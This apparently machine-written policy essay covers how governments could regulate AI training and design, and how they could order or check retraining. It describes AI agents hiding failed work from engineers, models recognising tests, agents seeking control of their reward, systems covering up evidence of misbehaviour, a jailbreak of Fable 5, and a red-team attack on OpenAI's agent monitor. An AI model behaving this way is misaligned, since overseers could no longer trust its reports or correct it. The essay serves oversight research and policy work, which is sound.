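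Readable reasoning helped the OpenAI and Apollo Research team detect evaluation awareness, but a model's written reasoning may not reliably reflect what it is doing. A company could satisfy a badly written rule with a model whose reasoning reads well but has little influence on its answers.

A strict rule could also keep developers from adopting a better design. Future models might reason more efficiently without words, and interpretability tools might one day make that reasoning easier to check than prose. But a company that keeps its models legible may lose business to one that does not, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage. The Code lists a decline in legibility as an example of something a company should report to the EU's AI Office, but does not prohibit it. For now that seems the better choice, because officials would learn of the change without having to decide in advance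 that it was wrong.

### Filtering dangerous training data

Data filtering is a form of capability control. A developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. This is particularly attractive for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can fine-tune these models, which means training them briefly again, and so undo safeguards that the developer added later.

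The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version used a small classifier to check whether some of the flagged documents were really dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

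The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so an attacker with a larger budget might still succeed. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

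Filtering had a smaller effect in one large commercial model. Before releasing the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

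This is partly because Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by further training K3, as its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues started with an untrained model. Another reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages of training but kept ordinary coding tasks, and that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. A developer can probably withhold specialised facts about viruses more easily than an ability that comes with writing good software.

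An inspector could examine the list of terms, the classifier, a sample of the documents it removed and kept, and records showing that the developer trained on the filtered data. A law could also require the filter to remove, say, 95% of the dangerous documents in a sample labelled by experts. Moonshot's figures show why the inspector should also test the model, since a developer could carry out the prescribed filtering and still release a model that is very good at hacking.

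A filtering requirement could also go out of date quickly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with repeated training steps that make a model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They tested this on a model with a billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. A statute that banned dangerous text from every stage of training could outlaw this method, because the model has to process the text to get worse at predicting it.

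Other researchers would control access to hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences in training, then teaching the model to give the hazardous answer only when the marker is present. This could preserve knowledge that legitimate scientists need, but it seems a poor fit for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights who knew the marker could presumably add it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters. The developer can delete these parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

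All of these methods limit what a model knows. A model that had never read about viruses could still rewrite a failing test and report success. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats filtering against misalignment as a separate line of research. Developers might, for example, remove stories about treacherous AI systems, or documents that explain how companies test and monitor their models. Removing the documents about testing and monitoring could make tests harder to recognise, but it would also make the model less useful for safety research. What to remove is also much less clear than it is for biological weapons. Research published in October 2026 showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

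### Limiting computing power

Existing laws use computing power to decide which developers have duties. A design rule would go further and prohibit any training run above a fixed number of operations, or require permission for it. The inspector's calculation is simple:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach a cap of 10^26 operations after about 145 days. An official could check the total against purchase records, electricity use and the data centre's logs, without testing or understanding the model.

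More computing power has generally produced more capable models, so a cap would probably slow the growth of capabilities for a time, but it would not directly change a model's aims. Its effect would also weaken as training became more efficient. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 would allow a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^26 operations to train today. Like the existing thresholds, a cap on training would not count the extra computing power a finished model uses when it works longer on a task.

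The Code asks companies to tell the AI Office about new designs that use computing power much more efficiently, and about techniques that make it easier to spread training across several sites. These reports would help officials adjust a cap. A cap written into a statute is harder to change, and legislators could easily leave it unchanged after it had stopped restraining anyone. Lowering it later would mean restricting models that companies had already built.

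The one advantage of a cap over the other design rules is that it does not prescribe a safety technique, so developers could still adopt better methods of filtering or monitoring. A cap would also give them a stronger incentive to make training efficient, which is useful commercially but would gradually defeat the cap's purpose.

### Barring long-term planning agents

The most restrictive proposal is to ban a type of system. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to choose the plans that best serve a goal over a long period. They were most concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning. A capable agent trained this way could have reason to seize control of its own reward and stop people from interfering. Testing would not establish whether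 such an agent was safe, because the agent might recognise the test. They also recommended strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents.

An inspector could check compliance with the proposed rule by looking at how the developer trained the system, without having to measure honesty. In reinforcement learning, a developer often multiplies a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value if γ is 0.9999, but only about 0.004% if γ is 0.99. A law could set a maximum for γ or for the length of the tasks used in training.

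Developers could get round either limit. A "step" may last a second or a day, so the same γ can describe very different horizons. A company could also train an agent on short tasks and use ordinary software to link many of them. A model trained on short tasks might still acquire a longer-term aim through goal misgeneralisation.

The danger is partly a theoretical prediction, and nobody has shown that shorter horizons would prevent it in commercial systems. The ban would also be costly, because long tasks are now an important selling point. Moonshot advertises K3.1 Pro's "long-horizon coding capabilities" and describes a project in which the model worked through 167 missions to make a simulated human walk. A low limit would prohibit products that customers already use. If legislators confined the ban to dangerously capable agents, officials would need a way to recognise them, and could not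 rely on the agents' test results.

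## Finding the legal power to order changes in training or architecture

Developers are bound by a limit on planning horizons, or any other design rule, only if an official has the legal authority to impose it. Courts already have enough authority to deal with the hiring tool. If a court finds a breach of Title VII, it can order the employer to stop using the tool and to compensate the women the tool rejected. The discrimination ends when the employer changes how it selects people, so the court doesn't have to order changes to the model. When an agent deceives its own developer, the problem is in the model's weights, and the obvious remedy is more training, which few officials anywhere can order.

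A government could seek five powers over a model: to demand information about it, to block or withdraw it, to order its deletion, to order the developer to fix a fault, and to prescribe how developers train or build models. An order to fix a fault responds to evidence about one model and can let the developer choose how to fix it, whereas a power to prescribe training applies to every developer in advance.

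### American powers over data, cars and aircraft

The United States has no general regulator of AI models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies delete them. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about the feature and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithm derived from personal information that its Kurbo app had collected from children as young as eight without their parents' permission.

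In both cases the legal fault was in how the company had handled people's data. A developer could train a deceptive agent entirely on lawful data, and the FTC could not rely on these precedents to order the agent's deletion. Both companies also agreed to the terms, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose them on an unwilling defendant.

The FTC went further in 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. It alleged that the company's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, more often in mainly Black and Asian areas. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and made it delete the algorithms developed from shoppers' images. The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices, meaning practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It could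 cite shoppers whom staff had searched or accused. An agent that misleads its developer's engineers has not yet injured any consumer. The FTC would have a better case if the company had advertised the agent as honest, because false advertising is unlawful whatever the model's aims.

In the car industry, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require manufacturers to fix safety defects free of charge, including defects in software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update that added warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The agency later examined crashes in the updated cars to find out whether the fix had worked.

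The Federal Aviation Administration also approves designs in advance. It certifies the design of an aircraft and all its component parts, and separately approves the manufacture of copies (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). An aviation official could therefore refuse to certify an autopilot that hid faults from pilots. Nuclear reactors need a construction permit and an operating licence. But each of these powers applies to one industry, and none covers a general-purpose model that writes payment software.

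In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under an emergency law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, requiring developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Act allows the president to collect information and to direct supplies needed for national defence. Critics objected that Congress had written it to secure supplies, not to prevent accidents with new technology. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of the Act might support reporting requirements but would not let officials restrict a model's release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had challenged it in court.

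### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government found a way to withdraw a general-purpose model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

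The letter followed a report that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained help with hacking. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

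According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it send a particular company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

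It was hard for the department to show that anyone had exported anything. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

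The department could reply that access does transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version of it called object code. An expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet export rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

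Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible, particularly over the weights and perhaps over outputs that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those outputs. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

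This power would work poorly against a deceptive model. It removed a product worldwide in an evening, but it would not have stopped Anthropic's American engineers from using the same model internally. It also includes no authority to order retraining. The government obtained other changes by bargaining, as a company that wants its product back may accept conditions that officials have no authority to impose. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

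### Whether a licensing system resulted

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national-security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. The order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

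The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a licensing system already exists in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was voluntary only in a weak sense. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

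However, no published rule required OpenAI to wait, and a White House official described the export controls as "a last resort" after hours of failed talks. The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. The dispute depends largely on what counts as a licence. If it means a permission legally required for release, nobody has shown that GPT-5.6 needed one. But OpenAI still held back a product until officials were satisfied, and other developers have reason to expect the same treatment.

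The arrangement also lacks the features that make ordinary licensing predictable. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The known benchmark concerns hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but habitually hid its failures might never come under review.

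### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has much clearer powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can ask for access to the running model and to source code. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

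The Commission's requests are effectively binding, because a provider that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the Union. It has had these powers for only four months. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how far they extend.

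If a company sold the deceptive agent in Europe and an evaluation found that it regularly hid failures in dangerous work, the Commission could probably require the company to correct this behaviour. Companies often reduce a model's risks through further training, but Article 93 does not mention retraining, and EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission could therefore defend an order more easily if it specified the reduction in risk and let the company choose the method. It has no general power to prescribe how companies train models to be honest. The Act does, however, regulate the training data of hiring tools, although the EU has postponed those rules.

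Withdrawal and recall also apply only to products on the market, so they would achieve little against a model that a company used only in its own American offices. In December 2024 Europe's data-protection authorities said that data-protection law allows them to order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. As with the FTC's settlements, they would order deletion because of the data, not the model's behaviour.

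### China and the United Kingdom

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop producing it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model to prevent the content from recurring, but the final version dropped this deadline. Officials can also inspect a provider and require it to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

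To use these powers, an official has to read the content and compare it with a list of prohibitions, such as the one on inciting subversion of the state. A model's false message to an engineer about a failed repair would probably not violate any of them. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a model used only internally. They require providers to prevent discrimination when selecting training data and when designing and refining models, but impose no similar duty to prevent models from deceiving their developers.

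The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the country lacks, among other things, any power to obtain access to a model or to restrict or halt its deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator. If its staff concluded that a model was deceptive and the company disagreed, the company could release the model anyway. A new statute would solve only part of this problem, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China.

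The table summarises the powers that apply to general-purpose models, leaving out those confined to one industry.

| Power | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | FTC inquiries and state disclosure laws | Yes | Yes, from public services | No specific power |
| Block or withdraw | Export controls, on disputed authority | Yes | Yes, for public services | No specific power |
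| Order deletion | FTC settlements about data or consumer harm | Under data-protection law | Not named in the 2023 measures | No specific power |
| Order a fix | No general power | Yes, for systemic risk | Yes, for unlawful content | No specific power |
| Prescribe training | No | Only for high-risk systems | Some rules on training data | No |

### Whether an American agency could order retraining

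Suppose the Commerce Department tests a model that an American developer already uses internally and plans to sell. In 3% of cases where a repair is impossible, the model hides its failure from the company's engineers. The department orders the company to stop using the model until retraining brings the rate below 0.1%, and the company sues.

Lawyers at an agency that wanted to order a change in training or architecture would first ask which statute authorises it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court reviewed an Environmental Protection Agency plan that would have pushed coal plants to produce less electricity or to subsidise cleaner sources. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base its standards on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorise the agency to restructure the energy market. Under the major questions doctrine,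 an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

In deciding whether the order raises a major question, a judge would look at the power behind it, even if the department argued that it was one order about one model. A department that can make this company retrain its model can presumably do the same to every other developer. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a federal system for approving AI models would raise a major question, and note that private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the necessary authority over what AI models can do.

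Until 2024 the Commerce Department might have relied on an ambiguous statute, because courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of unclear wording. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive if its reasoning is thorough and consistent over time. If the department relied on export law, it would struggle to show consistency, because it stated for years in advisory opinions that remote access was not an export. Retraining a model inside California is even less like exporting it than remote access is.

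Even under a clear statute, the company could challenge the agency's order in court. Courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, including those that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the evidence. The company could dispute both the 3% figure, which came from artificial tests, and the 0.1% limit, which has no accepted scientific basis.

Rulemaking could also be too slow. If the agency first had to set the limit in a general rule, White House officials could take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public might have 60 days to comment, and a final review could take another 90. Those steps could take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Agencies can skip public comment for good cause, as aviation officials did in 2003 when they made it possible to revoke the certificates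 of pilots considered security risks. Congress could also write a shorter timetable into the statute.

### Code, weights and freedom of speech

The company would also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. He won in the lower courts because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only a machine reads. Its decision is not a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), other appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects code as expression but leaves the government more freedom to regulate what the code does. The Supreme Court has never settled the matter.

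Weights resemble object code more than source code. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the training algorithms as speech, since people write and discuss them, but not the weights. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) likewise treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a model's outputs are usually not anyone's expression, because developers design models to produce statements that neither they nor their users have thought of.

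The opposing view threatens a retraining order more directly. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that a company exercises editorial control when it chooses training data, sets alignment objectives and shapes a model's guardrails. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised a similar right for social media companies that select and arrange posts. If a model's alignment objectives have the same protection, an official who orders retraining is like an official who edits a newspaper. However, Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds signs in the same decision that almost every justice doubted whether using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that setting.

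The newspaper comparison is convincing for some orders. If officials told a company to change how its model discusses immigration, they would be interfering with opinion. The comparison is much less convincing for an order about a model that falsely reports to its developer's engineers that a failed test has passed, because the company isn't conveying a message through that report and is itself misled by it. An order to make a model "honest" on every subject would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge than one limited to the model's reports about its own work, because officials would have to decide what was true.

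Even a narrow order might change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Training a model to report its failures could similarly change how it talks about other things, and the company could call that accidental censorship. The agency could reduce this risk by letting the company choose the training method and check for side effects.

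A judge who found some protected speech would then have to decide how strong the government's reasons must be. If the order regulates the model's function regardless of any idea it expresses, the order must be substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important, so preventing serious AI accidents should qualify. If the order targets particular content, the interest must be compelling and the order narrowly tailored to it. The Supreme Court upheld a restriction of this kind, on support for terrorist groups, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect judges to see a case about biological weapons as similar to *Holder*, but warn that some courts may find loss of control too abstract.

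### Compelled disclosure

An agency that could not order retraining might instead make the company publish its deception results. This also raises a First Amendment question, because the government would be compelling speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards a court might apply. The most lenient, from the case *Zauderer*, permits compelled commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Under a middle standard, a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech, and few laws survive it.

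Courts long applied the lenient standard, usually, to laws that required businesses to disclose facts. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from pregnancy centres opposed to abortion. Courts have since rejected required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. The federal appeals court for California also blocked a law requiring online services to report on the dangers their products pose to children, reasoning that it made businesses give opinions.

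xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing how this applies to AI. It challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law but applied the middle standard, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed.

These cases favour disclosure of plain facts, such as the selection rates for men and women that bias law already uses. A statement that a model is likely to deceive people, or might contribute to a catastrophe, is a judgement on a question that experts dispute. SB 53 requires companies to publish both plain facts about a new model and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the summaries look easier to challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. A rule could require the developer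 to state how many deception tests it ran, how it designed them and how often the model failed, without requiring it to call the model dangerous.

### Federal preemption of state law

A state might itself try to order retraining. State legislatures do not need authority from Congress, so *West Virginia v. EPA* would not stop them, but federal law preempts (overrides) state law where the two conflict or where Congress says so. The president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the Trump administration's approach as coordinated executive action meant to press courts and agencies into disabling state AI laws.

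The administration could argue that differing state rules place too heavy a burden on interstate commerce, which the Constitution can forbid even without an act of Congress. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that applied to all pork sold in the state, although farmers elsewhere produced nearly all of it. California could cite that decision to defend a rule on models sold there, but a rule that controlled how a company trained models in Texas for customers in New York would be harder to defend.

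Congress could settle the question, and its wording could affect bias and alignment rules very differently. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House published in June 2026, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. It exempted general laws and rules on what happens after deployment. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which included setting training objectives, adjusting weights and deciding before deployment whether a model was safe enough. A state order to retrain a deceptive model before release would clearly fall within that definition. The draft would not have affected Title VII, which is federal law, and a state law on how employers use hiring tools would probably have survived as well.

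The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that such a clause would have most affected the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have replaced much of their content with federal duties, but its definition of a critical safety incident left out a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer. It could have displaced SB 53's deception clause without a similar replacement. The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. A state chatbot law that companies can obey only by retraining their models might count as regulating either one, and Bullock points out that courts have no precedent for interpreting the phrase "specifically regulating".

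### What a statute would have to contain

Under *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Loper Bright*, a statute would have to name an agency and state plainly that it may order a developer to correct a model and to stop using it until the correction is made. The statute should expressly cover internal use, since a court might otherwise assume that Congress meant only products on sale. The agency would also need explicit authority to set and revise technical limits. Congress can still grant this authority under *Loper Bright*, because judges must respect a choice that Congress has clearly delegated to an agency. Requiring audits would not be enough. Bullock criticises the June draft for not making clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate, and doubts that courts would let the agency fill the gap by reading its powers broadly.

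The First Amendment gives Congress a reason to define the behaviour narrowly. A statute could cover models that give false reports about their own actions, tamper with tests or disable monitoring, without regulating what they say on other subjects. It should also let the agency require a result without dictating the training data or the reward, which keeps officials further from anything that resembles editing. Congress would have to support the definition with evidence of harm, preferably from incidents outside the laboratory, because judges may be sceptical of a danger seen only in tests.

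If courts regard a model as expressive, an order that keeps it off the market also resembles a licensing requirement for speech. The Supreme Court has required such licensing to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden of proof on the government. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, since including the safeguards is better than risking the whole statute in court.

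The Atlantic Council proposes similar limits on emergency orders. Officials would have to send Congress a written finding of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. These limits would have made the June 2026 episode easier to contest. They would work less well against a deceptive model, because the harm may not yet be broad, and retraining and retesting could take longer than 30 days. A statute could set a lower standard of proof for suspending a model's access to important systems than for withdrawing it from every customer. It could also let the suspension last until the company had completed an agreed set of tests.

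Congress should also specify which state laws it is overriding. If it wants one national rule on training, it can limit preemption to the state duties that the federal statute replaces, so that state incident reporting does not end before a federal version exists.

Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Retraining orders also face a practical obstacle, because a developer can retrain its own copy of a model but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Regulators would therefore need the power to order retraining before the developer publishes the weights, when the evidence of harm is usually weakest.

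## Checking whether developers comply

Even if Congress gave an agency clear power to order retraining, officials would still need to find out whether the developer had obeyed. To check a hiring tool's impact ratio, they need to know only whether the tool selected each applicant and which group each applicant belongs to. An undisclosed chatbot is even easier to detect, because an official can start a conversation on the company's website and see whether a notice appears, without the company's cooperation or knowledge.

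An official who wanted to confirm that an AI agent had stopped hiding failed repairs would depend on the developer for almost everything, including the model, its training records and the engineers who could explain them. Compliance with bias rules is therefore much easier to check, but New York City has made poor use of this advantage.

### The enforcement record of Local Law 144

Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool to have it audited annually, publish the results and tell applicants that they use it. The law took effect in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

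These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent the notice by email. An employer can decide that its tool is outside the law, which applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same program and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Investigators can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't (the study's term for this is "null compliance").

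Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have produced results that even, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to keep it private. A discrimination case built on a published ratio could cost far more than the highest fine, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation. The city mostly waited for complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect a violation.

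In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. DiNapoli's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's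 recommendations.

None of these failures happened because bias is hard to measure. The Comptroller's staff found more problems by reviewing the companies more carefully, and the city could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by narrowing employers' discretion and keeping a public register of audits. More careful review by officials would not be enough to check a claim about a model's alignment.

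### Levels of access to a model

Outside evaluators have usually tested models by sending them questions and reading the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough, and distinguishes it from white-box access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer trained and deployed it. The table applies these categories to the agent that hides failed repairs and has a separate row for staff.

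| Access | What an evaluator can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Set impossible repairs and count the false reports | Whether the agent behaves the same way in real work |
| The model's internals | Examine its internal activity, search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and retrain a copy | What the developer rewarded and already knew |
| Training and deployment records | Find out which behaviour earned rewards and what happened in real use | Whether the records are complete and accurate |
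| Staff | Ask which results looked odd and which tests nobody ran | Whether employees feel free to answer |

An agent's honest answers to test queries prove little on their own, because the agent may have recognised the tests or the developer may have trained it on very similar ones.

Access to the model's internals gives the evaluator more ways to test it. If some internal activity seems to represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested, the evaluator can suppress that activity and see whether false reports appear. Brief retraining can bring out an ability that the model was hiding. The evaluator can also calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would make a false report more likely. The training records would show whether the test scenarios, or close copies of them, were in the training data.

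Better access does not guarantee a correct answer, because interpretability tools are unreliable and records can be wrong. Unlike a hiring program, which does not normally alter the employer's files, an AI agent might alter the logs of its own work. METR, the evaluation group that drafted the sample safety framework, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In its summary in *Updates*, METR recommends protecting monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

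Some companies have begun to let outsiders do more than query their models. In a pilot project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. In a separate exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to *METR* (2026), published by the news site Bot Mutiny. A regulator would need to return to test such fixes.

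Evaluators also need a definite claim to check. An employer's statement that its impact ratio is 0.85 is either right or wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, recommends that outside investigators concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge their conclusions.

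### METR's assessment of Anthropic

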